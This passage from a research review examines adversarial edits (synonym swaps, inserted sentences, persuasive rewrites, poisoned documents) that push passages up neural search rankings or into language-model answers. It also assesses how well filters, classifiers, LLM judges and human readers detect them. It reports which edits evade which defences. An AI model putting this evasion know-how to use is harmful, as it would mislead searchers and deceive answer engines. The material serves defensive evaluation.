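| Acceptability below 0.67 | 85.8% | 86.6% | 44.5% | 26.2% |
| Perplexity above 44.0 | 76.4% | 45.4% | 27.6% | 26.5% |
| Spam score above 0.16 | 25.8% | 44.7% | 68.9% | 28.5% |

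All three filters flag more than a quarter of the original passages, so a detection rate of 26% or 28% on edited passages means that the filter detected almost none of the edits. This happened with perplexity on IDEM and with the spam score on PRADA. The spam score flagged PRADA's edited passages slightly less often than the originals (25.8% against 28.1%).

### Why the order reverses

Acceptability and perplexity do much better on word substitution than on inserted sentences, while the spam score does the opposite.

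PRADA's misplaced synonyms damage the grammar in many places, and each one also makes the words after it harder to predict. But the new words mostly differ from one another, so no single word accumulates a large TF-IDF weight.

IDEM's added sentence is usually grammatical and predictable, so it has little effect on acceptability and perplexity scores, but it contains query words that raise the spam score.

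PAT falls in between. The acceptability classifier flags its prefix, which is rarely a proper sentence, as often as it flags PRADA's substitutions. The perplexity detector flags only 45.4%, probably because PAT chooses its tokens partly for fluency.

Discarding every text that any of the three filters flags would remove 1 − 0.738 × 0.735 × 0.715 = 61% of the originals if the filters' false alarms were independent. The false alarms probably overlap, which would lower the figure, but not below the 28.5% that the spam score flags by itself.

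### Classifiers that have seen the edits

A filter like perplexity uses no information about manipulation, so Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the training pairs, labelling the originals 0 and the edited passages 1. The next table gives the share of passages that RoBERTa flagged when given only the passage.

| Edits in the training data | PRADA | PAT | IDEM | Originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
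| PRADA only | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| PAT only | 11.6% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| IDEM only | 2.2% | 11.7% | 96.1% | 2.6% |
| All three | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.6% | 1.6% |

A RoBERTa detector trained on all three editing methods caught 97.7% of the edited passages with few false alarms. When it was trained only on PRADA, which replaces words with synonyms, it caught almost none of the 3,472 passages edited by IDEM, which inserts a sentence. It had presumably learned to detect misplaced synonyms, which the inserted sentences don't contain.

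After training on IDEM, BERT caught 26.6% of PAT's edits, while RoBERTa caught 11.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that IDEM and PAT are similar enough for some of the training to transfer. Both methods add text without changing the original. But BERT trained on PAT caught only 4.1% of IDEM's edits.

The acceptability filter's accuracy on the mixed test set is 73.1%, higher than that of every RoBERTa trained on a single method without the query (66.1% to 68.4%). But this comparison favors the filter because half of the test passages are edited. In a real list of candidates, a detector that misses most unfamiliar edits but rarely flags an original would do much less harm than one that flags a quarter of all passages.

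A search company can train a detector on published editing methods, but it doesn't know which methods people are using on its results. The 97.7% detection rate applies if they use the methods the detector was trained on. If they use a new method, the rate could be lower, even zero, and the company wouldn't know what the detector had missed.

### How the query misleads a classifier

Chen and colleagues also trained versions that received the query along with the passage. With the query, RoBERTa did better on the test pairs, catching 99.2% of the edited passages and flagging only 0.5% of the originals. But on full lists of candidates, it discarded more relevant passages, 0.13 per query compared with 0.02 without the query.

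In the training pairs, an edited passage matches its query closely because it was edited to do so. The original ranked between 51 and 1,000 and usually matched the query poorly. A classifier that sees both the query and the passage can therefore tell edited passages from originals by judging relevance, without learning anything about manipulation.

For the query about watering ferns, the edited greenhouse passage mentions watering them and the original doesn't, so the classifier can treat answering the query as a sign of editing. It may then reject a gardening page that really explains how often to water ferns. The paired test couldn't reveal this fault because its originals also came from below rank 50, where few passages are relevant.

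Chen and colleagues conclude that the classifier should not receive the query. Adding relevant, unedited passages to the training data might also help, since the classifier could then no longer identify edited passages just by whether they match the query.

### Two true flags among 263

The test pairs contain as many edited passages as originals, but a list of 1,000 candidates with three edited passages is 99.7% original. This changes what a flag means. Precision is the share of flags that are correct:

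precision = (E × d) / (E × d + O × f)

At its threshold of 0.67, the acceptability filter detects 72.4% of edited passages across all three methods and wrongly flags 26.2% of originals. In a list of 3 edited passages and 997 originals, it flags 3 × 0.724 = 2.2 edited passages and 997 × 0.262 = 261 originals. About 2 of its 263 flags are correct, so its precision is 0.8%. At the same threshold, its precision on the test pairs is 73%.

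RoBERTa without the query does much better, with 2.9 correct flags and about 16 false ones, but five out of six flags are still wrong. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1.6% to about 0.3% for half of its flags to be right.

Accuracy is not a useful measure for such a list. A detector that never flags anything correctly classifies 997 of the 1,000 passages, for an accuracy of 99.7%, while the acceptability filter's accuracy is 73.6%.

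Security researchers call this problem the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper, which argued that detecting intrusions into computer systems requires a very low false-alarm rate. Erbacher thinks many researchers still don't appreciate how low it has to be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision together with the detection rate, and warns that precision is misleading if the test data contain too many attacks, as with the 73% above.

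Three edited passages per list is an experimental choice. The real share of edited passages is unknown and probably varies a lot between, say, a query about ferns and one about car insurance.

### What filtering costs the ranking

To measure the effect on search results, Chen and colleagues filtered the candidates for each test query and ranked the rest with the ranking model. They scored the result with MRR@10, which rises as the first relevant passage gets closer to the top of the list.

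| Candidates given to the ranking model | MRR@10 | Relevant passages discarded per query |
|---|---|---|
| No edited passages, no filter | 0.392 | none |
| Up to three edited passages, no filter | 0.360 | none |
| The same, after the spam filter | 0.122 | 0.74 |
| After the perplexity filter | 0.273 | 0.31 |
| After the acceptability filter | 0.304 | 0.26 |
| After RoBERTa with the query | 0.345 | 0.13 |
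| After RoBERTa without the query | 0.384 | 0.02 |

In this test, the edits lower MRR@10 by 0.032, and the acceptability filter meant to stop them lowers it by another 0.056. The filter discards 0.26 relevant passages per query, and because a query typically has only one, about a quarter of the queries lose their answer. RoBERTa and BERT, both without the query, are the only detectors in the benchmark that improve on using no detector. RoBERTa recovers about three quarters of the loss caused by the edits.

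MRR@10 probably understates the harm done by the acceptability filter. For each query, the filter discards an average of 2.6 passages that would have ranked above the relevant one, and only 0.2 of those are edited. Removing the 2.4 unedited passages moves the relevant passage up and improves the score, even though some of them may be good answers that nobody labelled.

Chen and colleagues then tuned the thresholds for MRR@10 instead of accuracy. The best acceptability threshold fell from 0.67 to 0.06, which nearly switched the filter off. It caught 0.1% of the edited passages, and MRR@10 stayed at 0.360. RoBERTa without the query still caught 96.8% at a stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, and MRR@10 rose slightly to 0.385.

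That result applies to editing methods the classifiers had seen in training, since those in the ranking test were trained on all three. A classifier trained only on PRADA would leave nearly every PAT and IDEM passage in the list.

### Newer passage classifiers

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) trained two classifiers based on ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT. Their edits put query words into unrelated passages, or sentences unrelated to the query into relevant passages. Readers then see those sentences because the passages rank highly.

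The classifiers differed only in the inserted sentences they were trained on. One was trained on ordinary sentences from MS MARCO, and the other on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hateful statements. On two sets of MS MARCO queries, the ToxiGen classifier missed 26.3% and 24.8% of the ordinary sentences, while the MS MARCO classifier missed at most 2.2% of the hateful ones. Training on varied sentences seems to have helped the MS MARCO classifier detect unfamiliar content.

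This is a much smaller failure than RoBERTa's in 2023, but the test was also easier, because only the source of the inserted sentences was new and the insertion method stayed the same. Some sentences went between two random words of another sentence, which leaves an obvious break whatever the new sentence is about. The MS MARCO classifier missed more when the subject matter was new. In a collection of research papers on COVID-19, it missed 8.9% of the ordinary sentences and 12.7% of the hateful ones.

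False-alarm rates were between 0.3% and 1.5% on most collections. The exception was FiQA, a collection of informal finance posts, where the MS MARCO classifier flagged 3.2% of the unedited passages and the ToxiGen classifier flagged 12.6%. Tamber and Lin suspect that the posts' coarse language looked like inserted abuse. Even a 1.2% rate would wrongly flag about 106,000 of the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages.

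Tamber and Lin also tried to protect a language model that rates relevance from 0 to 3. They told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, not to give the top score to passages with completely unrelated content. On one set of queries, the share of passages with a random inserted sentence that still got a 3 fell from 42.5% to 9.8%. About 90% still got at least a 2, which is arguably correct, since the scale defines 2 as an answer that may be hidden among extraneous information. The instruction also widened the average gap between GPT-4o's ratings and human ratings from 0.56 to 0.64 points.

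### Edits written by language models

The most recent tests mostly concern generative engine optimisation, which means rewriting a page or product description so that a language model will rank it higher or cite it in an answer. The texts and ranking models differ from those in the MS MARCO experiments, so the detection rates aren't directly comparable, but the edits are much closer to what a site owner could produce today.

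Perplexity filters are close to useless against rewritten documents. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested seven rewriting methods on five 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models used the rewritten document as a source in 50.3% of their answers without a defence and 50.0% with a perplexity filter. Liu and colleagues had warned in the AttChain paper that such a filter would either flag too many originals or miss many edits.

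In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 editing methods on 729 descriptions, mostly of products. One of their filters searches for promotional words and phrases such as "top choice". Another uses a language model to judge whether any of the text is meant to sway the ranking rather than help shoppers. They set this judge's threshold so that it flagged 6% of the original descriptions, the same rate as the keyword filter. The last column below is the perplexity of the edited text divided by that of the original.

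| Edit | Flagged by keyword filter | Flagged by judge | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (originals) | 6% | 6% | 1.00 |
| Token suffix (StealthRank) | 54% | 100% | 4.32 |
| Added quotations | 40% | 76% | 0.70 |
| Added statistics | 19% | 74% | 0.83 |
| More authoritative tone | 31% | 10% | 0.86 |
| Several styles combined | 74% | 31% | 0.43 |

Again, the detectors catch different edits. All four rewrites have lower perplexity than the originals, so a perplexity filter would tend to pass them more often than the originals. The judge catches most of the added quotations and statistics but misses most changes of tone. The keyword filter does best on the combined rewrite, flagging it 74% of the time.

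Detection rates alone would also overstate how well the judge works. For the combined rewrite and the authoritative tone, it mostly flagged edits that hadn't raised the description's rank. It missed more than 90% of the edits that moved a description to first place. Nimase and colleagues therefore replace each flagged edit with the original text and report how much of the average rank gain remains. The combined rewrite keeps 86% of its gain after the judge's filtering, but only 12% after the keyword filter's.

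The judge's flag rate also depended on which model wrote the edits. For one method, it flagged 60% of edits written by a Llama model and 22% of those written by a Qwen model. The judge was a Qwen model of the same size, so it may have been less likely to flag prose like its own, but a difference in writing quality could also explain the gap. Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. One that Nimase and colleagues set for 5% false alarms on four of their datasets flagged 43% of the original texts in the fifth.

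### Looking for persuasion

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score each text from 0 to 1 on five rhetorical devices: appeals to authority, appeals to popularity, urgency, comparisons with rivals, and a narrative that leads to a verdict. In practice, the detector flags a text when any device scores about 0.8 or higher. Two simpler checks run alongside it, one for strange strings and one for inflated relevance.

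The main test used 1,152 edits in which a language model had added either a chain of reasoning or an invented review. The detector caught 89.6% of the reasoning edits and 96.2% of the review edits, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. A perplexity filter at nearly the same false-alarm rate caught 2.8% and 5.4%.

Most of these edits were in Amazon product listings. On MS MARCO web passages, the detector caught only 50% of the reasoning edits and 77% of the review edits. With 96 edits of each type, the 95% interval for the 50% rate runs from about 40% to 60%. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the edits' style, since an argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch.

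A plain length check caught 87.2% and 80.2% with 1.1% false alarms, because the edited texts had a median of 4,444 characters and the originals 1,240. To test whether their own detector was just measuring length, Yu and colleagues shortened the edited texts to the length of ordinary descriptions. The length check then did no better than guessing, but the persuasion scores still separated the groups with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.96, so they measure something besides length. At the fixed threshold, however, the detector stopped few of the shortened edits that had worked.

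The judge in *SCI-Defense* also misses most edits that don't add an argument. It flagged 1.9% of descriptions stuffed with keywords and 2.7% of those with added statistics, barely above its rate for the originals. The judge in *GEO-Bench* flagged 74% of the edits that added statistics. Its higher false-alarm rate explains only part of the gap, because the AUROC for these edits also differs, at 0.96 in *GEO-Bench* and 0.75 in *SCI-Defense*. The same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the statistics in both studies, but the descriptions, judges and questions were different. A description of a language-model detector is therefore of little use without the question the model had to answer.

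### Demoting edited pages

Li and colleagues trained a ranking model to place rewritten documents lower instead of flagging them. Each training example contained the original document, its rewritten version and another relevant, unedited document. The model learned to rank both unedited documents above the rewritten one. This addresses the weakness of the 2023 classifiers that received the query, because the model can no longer identify the edit from relevance alone.

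With GPT-5.5 writing the answers, the new ranking model reduced the use of rewritten documents from 45.5% to 10.1%. Adding written guidance for the answering model reduced it further to 5.0%, and the average over all five models was 6.2%. The training examples came from three of the seven rewriting methods, but the combined defence also worked on the other four, though less consistently on two of them.

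That is a far better result for unfamiliar edits than in 2023. But the seven methods share an aim and are probably more alike than a swapped synonym and an inserted sentence. Each test list also had one rewritten document among ten, more than thirty times the share in the 2023 ranking test. The answering models would sometimes have used the original document too, so with a rate of 6.2%, a rewritten page may do worse than the original would have.

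Li and colleagues point out that statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing are also features of good, honest writing. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a strict filter against promotional text could penalise small publishers who are only describing their products.

In a smaller test by Yu and colleagues, paraphrasing every listing before ranking stopped 98 of 105 successful edits but pushed 4.0% of the honest items out of the top three. Their detector stopped 104 and displaced 0.6%. At the 1.2% false-alarm rate from the main test, the detector would still flag about 12,000 of a million honest listings. The system therefore records which check or persuasion device triggered each flag, so that the seller can dispute it.

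## What human readers notice

Most ranking papers back up their automatic measures with a small test on people. Liu and colleagues write that researchers use these tests to ask about imperceptibility, fluency and similarity of meaning. Bigdeli and colleagues asked their annotators about imperceptibility and fluency separately, which makes sense because a reader can find a text fluent and still suspect it, as might happen with the fern passage that has an added sentence about routers.

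Four questions in particular are easy to confuse.

| Question | What the reader sees | What guessing would give |
|---|---|---|
| How fluent is this text? | One text | No fixed value, so originals need ratings too |
| Has someone altered it? | One text | "Yes" equally often for edited texts and originals |
| Which words did they alter? | One text, usually after a warning | About the share of words that changed |
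| Which of these two did they alter? | An original and an edited text | 50% |

Readers who are asked the third question learn that there is something to find, and those asked the fourth also get an unedited text for comparison. Someone using a search engine has neither advantage and is probably not thinking about manipulation.

### A survey of 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked several of these questions in one survey. They recruited 378 adults, whereas most of the earlier tests in their overview had ten participants or fewer. Of the 378, 200 came through the paid research platform Prolific and the rest mainly through LinkedIn and university networks. The survey used over 3,000 texts of at most 50 words from film and business reviews. Nine methods had replaced words in these texts to mislead a classifier that sorts reviews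 into positive and negative.

The questionnaire first defined a "computer-altered" text as one in which a program has replaced some words. In the first part, each participant saw five edited texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time, and judged whether a person had written each text or a computer had altered it. In the second part, participants saw four more edited texts, were told exactly how many words had been changed, and had to find them. In the third part, they saw the same four texts next to their originals and answered questions about grammar and meaning.

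Readers judged 60.3% of the edited texts and 21.4% of the originals to be computer-altered. In the guessing game, that gap gives an advantage of 0.19, the same as for the workers in the 2020 survey by Morris and colleagues. The rate for edited texts ranged from 46.5% to 68.5% depending on the method, so even the lowest rate was more than twice that of the originals. Some edits also changed the meaning. Readers agreed with the review's official label for 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the edited texts.

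When readers didn't know how many words had changed, they marked 45.3% of the changed words. This figure covers only texts they had already called altered, and it ignores words marked by mistake, so a reader who marked every word would score 100%. When readers knew the number, they found 52.4% and could no longer mark every word. In this part, about a quarter of the words in the average text had changed, so random choices would have found about a quarter of them. The 52.4% also includes texts that readers might never have suspected, so knowing the number probably helped by more than the seven-point difference.

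Clarity had a strong effect on whether readers noticed the edits. Readers called 86.8% of the edited texts altered when they found the meaning unclear, and 25.5% when they found it very clear. Grammar probably mattered too, although Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that it didn't. They write that readers reported more grammar errors in texts they took for originals, but the researchers may have read the answers the wrong way round. The question was whether the text respected grammar rules. Readers who answered "no" called the text altered 73.0% of the time, compared with 44.6% for those who answered "yes", as one would expect if bad grammar arouses suspicion. This reading would also explain another odd result, that readers seemed to report fewer errors as the edits got larger.

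Readers were more suspicious when more words had changed, but the size of the edit had no measurable effect on the share of changed words they found. The survey deliberately covered a wide range of edit sizes, up to 40% of the words, and more than a quarter of the judgements in the first part were of texts with 35–40% changed. The overall rate of 60.3% therefore includes many heavy edits, and a method that usually replaces two or three words would probably arouse less suspicion.

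The effect of language proficiency is less clear. People with professional proficiency in English called 64.6% of the edited texts altered, compared with 57.0% for native or bilingual speakers and 54.8% for people with limited working proficiency. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat the higher rate as better detection. But their breakdown covers only edited texts, so the professional group may have been more likely to call any text altered, edited or not. Native speakers did slightly better than people with limited proficiency at finding a known number of changed words (53.8% against 48.6%).

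### Readers who are not looking for an edit

All of these readers knew that a program might have altered the text. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) tested people who did not know this. The researchers held three workshops in which a total of 21 participants examined search engine results for problems such as bias. In the last task, participants searched for "Tylenol" and saw five results. One was a person's biography, which normally ranked 17th but which the researchers had pushed into the top five by adding keywords to its title and snippet.

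Participants at first accepted the ranking as genuine and became sceptical only after the workshop leaders asked them several times to look more closely. One then wrote that the snippet "reads strangely" and mentioned Tylenol multiple times. The edit was crude, and the researchers had shortened the list to make it easier to spot. The study gives no detection rate, and earlier tasks had given participants a good impression of the ranking model, which probably made them less critical. Still, participants had come to look for faults in search results, and they at first missed one that was easy to see once someone pointed them towards it.

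A warning also makes people suspect genuine material. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that, without a warning, viewers of a fake video were no more likely to notice anything unusual than viewers of genuine videos. Other viewers were told that at least one of five videos was fake and had to say which. Of those who chose exactly one, 39.3% picked the fake, about twice the 20% expected from guessing, but the other 60.7% chose a genuine video. A study of edited text that warns its readers and reports only how many edited texts they flagged leaves out how many unedited texts they wrongly flagged.

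Measured accuracy also depends on the answer options and the mix of texts. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) deals with ordinary AI rewriting, not adversarial edits. Its participants were right in 49.1% of 856 judgements, or 56.5% if "don't know" answers are excluded, and the paper calls this only slightly better than guessing. Three quarters of the judgements concerned AI-altered posts, and participants tended to assume that a human had written each post, which lowered their overall accuracy. They attributed 43.0% of the altered posts and about 22% of the human ones to AI, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

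### Which of two papers was altered

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, tested whether 31 master's and doctoral students who knew the field could spot edits that lead a language model acting as peer reviewer to give a scientific paper a higher score. The students first saw a clean paper and an edited one and had to say which was edited. Then they saw a single edited paper, were told what type of edit it contained, and had to find the edited paragraph. They could answer "can't distinguish" in both tasks.

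The published accuracies leave out the people who chose that option. The table below converts the accuracies back into counts, assuming 29 respondents for each type of edit, which fits all the published rates.

| Type of edit | Pair: right | Pair: wrong | Pair: can't tell | Paragraph: right | Paragraph: wrong | Paragraph: can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words (DeepWordBug) | 8 | 5 | 16 | 24 | 1 | 4 |
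| Stray punctuation (PuncAttack) | 15 | 2 | 12 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 10 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 20 | 2 |
| Synonyms (BERT-Attack) | 4 | 4 | 21 | 2 | 24 | 3 |
| New writing style (StyleAdv) | 16 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 15 | 10 |

Lin and colleagues call BERT-Attack the stealthiest method because readers identified the edited paper only 50% of the time. By this reconstruction, the 50% is four people out of eight, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 78%. The 21 people who couldn't tell are better evidence that the edit was hard to see.

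Misspellings and changes of style gave opposite results. Only eight readers picked out the paper with misspelled words from a pair, but 24 found the right paragraph once they knew what to look for. The misspellings affected less than 1% of the characters, so they were easy to miss when comparing two long papers. But they are the easiest kind of error to find in a deliberate search. According to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, proofreaders catch spelling mistakes more easily than errors of grammar or meaning, because they can see a spelling mistake by looking at a single word.

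The new writing style, which resembled the Bible, showed the opposite pattern. Sixteen readers recognised the edited paper when it was next to a clean one, but only four found the right paragraph without a clean paper for comparison. The comparison probably helped, but readers also knew different things about the edit in the two tasks, so the study can't separate the effect of the comparison from the effect of what they knew.

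### Thirty-two passages and two annotators

The IDEM paper has one of the best-known reader tests for edited search passages. Chen and colleagues mixed 32 edited passages from each method with 32 originals and split them into two groups. Two computer science graduate students who understood this kind of manipulation judged each group, marking every passage as normal (1) or attacked (0). The imperceptibility rating is the average of these marks, and kappa measures how far the two annotators agreed beyond chance. The two IDEM variants choose the inserted sentence from up to 100 and up to 500 candidates, respectively.

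| Passages | Imperceptibility | Approximate 95% interval | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.69 | 0.58–0.80 | 0.44 |
| Query+ | 0.36 | 0.24–0.48 | 0.55 |
| PRADA | 0.45 | 0.33–0.57 | 0.56 |
| Brittle-BERT | 0.50 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.43 |
| PAT | 0.55 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.69 |
| IDEM, 100 candidates | 0.78 | 0.68–0.88 | 0.11 |
| IDEM, 500 candidates | 0.64 | 0.52–0.76 | 0.54 |

The paper doesn't give the confidence intervals, but they follow from the number of judgements. Two annotators judged 32 passages, which makes 64 judgements per row, so the margin for the originals is 1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 64), or about 0.11. This is too narrow, because two judgements of the same passage are not independent. With a kappa of 0.44, the 64 judgements carry about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 0.14.

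The test detects a difference between Query+ and the originals, but not between either IDEM variant and the originals. PAT's difference from the originals (0.14) is also within the test's margin of about 0.17. One IDEM variant scored six judgements out of 64 above the originals, and the other scored three below. The two variants differ more from each other than either does from the originals, even though their perplexities and Grammarly scores are almost identical, so much of the difference between their scores (0.78 and 0.64) is probably chance.

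If the true ratings were 0.69 for originals and 0.64 for edited passages, researchers would need about 1,400 independent judgements of each type of passage to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What a kappa of 0.11 means

The higher IDEM rating, 0.78, comes with a kappa of only 0.11. Chen and colleagues find this reasonable because people will struggle to agree about passages whose edits are harder to see. But kappa can also be low for reasons that have nothing to do with how well an edit is hidden. Its formula is:

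kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator gives each answer. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, illustrate this with two examiners who looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. But they said yes to nearly every dog, so chance would have produced 86% agreement, and kappa was only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that yes and no were about equally common, the same number of agreements gave a kappa of 0.77.

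*High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this effect becomes noticeable when one answer makes up more than 60% of all answers. "Normal" made up 69% of the answers for the originals and 78% for the first IDEM variant. If both annotators gave that answer about equally often, chance agreement was 0.57 for the originals and 0.66 for IDEM. The kappas of 0.44 for the originals and 0.11 for IDEM then imply that the annotators agreed on roughly 24 of the 32 originals and 22 of the 32 IDEM passages. The gap between the kappas may therefore reflect a difference of only two passages.

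With so few passages, the 95% interval for the kappa of 0.11 runs from about −0.35 to 0.57, which includes the originals' 0.44.

Good concealment can explain why agreement is lower than for a clumsy edit that everyone recognises, but it also can't explain why agreement would fall below the level for unedited text. Annotators agreed moderately about which originals looked normal, perhaps because some had obvious mistakes and others didn't. They would treat perfectly hidden edits the same way, so those edits should have a rating near 0.69 and a kappa near 0.44.

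The 0.11 is more likely due to unreliable measurement. Researchers could check by having more annotators judge each passage, and by showing the same annotators some passages again a week later. If annotators often contradict their earlier answers, the ratings are unreliable.

### A larger test of fluent documents

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) studied documents planted to change the answer a language model writes from search results. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing rated 600 documents on several scales from 1 to 5. A document counted as flagged if its combined suspiciousness rating was 4 or higher.

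| Documents (150 of each) | Fluency | Suspiciousness | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.52 | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| Qian's method | 4.03 | 1.94 | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.83 | 3.58 | 56.7% |
| Older method without a fluency limit | 1.87 | 4.24 | 83.3% |

Annotators flagged 22 documents edited with Qian's method and 11 unedited ones (p = 0.064, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Qian warns that this result doesn't prove the edited documents are indistinguishable from unedited ones, and that a larger sample might reveal a gap. The best estimate is that editing doubled the flag rate, but the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from almost zero to about 14 percentage points.

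Average fluency and suspiciousness ratings each differ by about half a point between the edited and unedited documents, which also suggests that readers noticed something. The flag misses much of this difference because a document whose suspiciousness rises from 1 to 3 remains unflagged.

The annotators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74. But this figure covers all 600 documents, including those from the older method, many of which nearly everyone would find suspicious. These easy cases raise the overall agreement, so agreement may have been lower on the fluent documents, where it matters most.

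In a smaller test, Qian asked three volunteers with experience of editing Wikipedia whether each of 150 passages would survive a first review of new pages on the site. They thought 78% of the passages from Qian's method would survive, compared with 34% for PoisonedRAG and 12% for the older method. The implied rejection rates of 22%, 66% and 88% are all higher than the flag rates in the main study. The wording of the question may not be the reason, because the volunteers and the passages were different too.

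This second test included no unedited passages, so there is no baseline for the 78%.

### The mix of texts and the length of a session

In all these text studies, readers saw far more edited texts than they would in ordinary life. Half of the texts in the first part of Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey were edited, as were three quarters of Qian's documents and six out of seven passages in the IDEM test. IDEM's annotators marked 31% of the original passages as attacked, perhaps partly because they knew they were looking for manipulation.

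Research on other tasks suggests that the proportion of edited texts in a test affects the results. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of phishing, notes that half of its emails were fake, far more than most people receive, and that telling participants the aim of a study tends to make them suspicious. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people searching images found 58% of targets when half of the images contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did. They also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. If reading works the same way, the usual tests overstate both how many edits people would notice in practice and how many genuine texts they would wrongly suspect.

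The length of a session matters too. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of machine-written news, found that readers' accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgements before fatigue set in. The ten texts in the first part of Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey fall within the learning period, while each IDEM annotator had about 112 passages to judge.

A more realistic test would first show people search results without mentioning manipulation, and ask them about it only afterwards. It would include originals and harmless edits, and keep adversarial edits rare. Keeping them rare means the test needs many more readers. If one text in ten has an adversarial edit, a sample of 150 such texts requires 1,500 texts. If each person reads 20 texts, it would take 75 people to judge every text once, and at least 150 to measure agreement, since each text would need two readers.

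## Why the measures disagree about the same passages

Two papers, EMPRA and *Led to Mislead* (which introduced CRAFT), have applied most of these measures to the same editing methods. Amin Bigdeli is the first author of both. In each, the same set of edited passages can score better than unedited text on one measure and worse on another.

Bigdeli and colleagues posted the first version of the EMPRA paper in December 2024. The 2026 journal version has the same automatic scores but a new reader test. The figures here come from that version, except in the discussion of the older reader test.

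The table's first four columns of figures come from the EMPRA paper and cover 32 passages per row. The last two columns come from *Led to Mislead* and cover all the targets for 200 test queries, or about 2,000 passages. In the GPT-4 row, a November 2023 version of the model rewrote each passage in full.

| Passages | Perplexity | Mean acceptability | Passed the filter | Readers said "normal" | Perplexity, larger set | Mean acceptability, larger set |
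|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 35.1 | 0.73 | 78% | 0.75 | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | 53.4 | 0.66 | 84% | 0.66 | – | – |
| EMPRA | 35.3 | 0.61 | 72% | 0.58 | 40.0 | 0.6 |
| IDEM | 39.3 | 0.64 | 72% | 0.55 | 43.7 | 0.7 |
| AttChain | 37.6 | 0.61 | 66% | 0.55 | 46.5 | 0.6 |
| Query+ | 45.0 | 0.46 | 47% | 0.47 | – | – |
| PAT | 50.0 | 0.43 | 47% | 0.41 | 54.7 | 0.5 |
| PRADA | 126.2 | 0.40 | 31% | 0.52 | 118.4 | 0.5 |
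| Brittle-BERT | 115.0 | 0.20 | 6% | 0.16 | 135.3 | 0.2 |
| CRAFT (Llama version) | – | – | – | – | 42.5 | 0.8 |

Rows within a column are comparable, but the two perplexity columns are not comparable with each other, because the samples differ and the edits probably do too. For most of the older methods, *Led to Mislead* reports exactly the same ranking results on another set of queries as the EMPRA paper gives for the weaker of two versions.

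Both papers use the acceptability classifier as their filter, though the names they give their results don't make that obvious. The EMPRA paper reports "classification accuracy", which is the share of originals that pass the filter but the share of edited passages that it flags. The scores of 0.78 for the originals and 0.16 for the GPT-4 rewrites therefore look far apart, but they correspond to pass rates of 78% and 84%.

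*Led to Mislead* calls its measure the "adversarial detection pass". An earlier paper by the EMPRA team, *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025), used the same name for a different measure, based on asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would flag a text as adversarial. So two pass rates with the same label can come from unrelated detectors. The text of *Led to Mislead* states only one such rate, 4% for Brittle-BERT, which fits the 6% in the table. The others appear only as points on a chart.

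### A lower mean but a higher pass rate

GPT-4's rewrites have a lower mean acceptability than the originals (0.66 against 0.73), yet more of them pass the filter (84% against 78%). The same classifier produces both measures. As with the invented sets A and B earlier, they can disagree because the pass rate counts only whether each score passes the threshold, while the mean also depends on how far the score is from it.

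Assuming a threshold of 0.5, the rewrites that pass the classifier do so by a smaller margin, on average, than the originals that pass. Bigdeli and colleagues don't state a threshold, but the classifier's verdict normally switches at 0.5. At that threshold, 27 of the 32 rewrites and 25 of the 32 originals pass. The rewrites have an average score of 0.66, so even if the five that fail all scored 0, those that pass could average at most 0.66 × 32 / 27, or 0.78. The originals have an average score of 0.73, so even if the seven that fail all scored just under 0.5, those that pass would average at least (0.73 × 32 − 7 × 0.5) / 25, or 0.79.

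A likely reason is that GPT-4 changed good and bad passages alike. It probably repaired some of the fragments and mistakes that make an original fail, and Bigdeli and colleagues note that its text lacks the errors found in originals. GPT-4's text has a Grammarly quality score of 87, compared with 83 for the originals. But GPT-4 also made plain wording stiffer. For example, a passage about prenatal vitamins says that a pregnant woman's needs for certain nutrients "will increase". GPT-4's version calls the nutrients "pivotal" and says the needs undergo "a notable escalation". The classifier accepts both versions, though it may well be less confident about the second.

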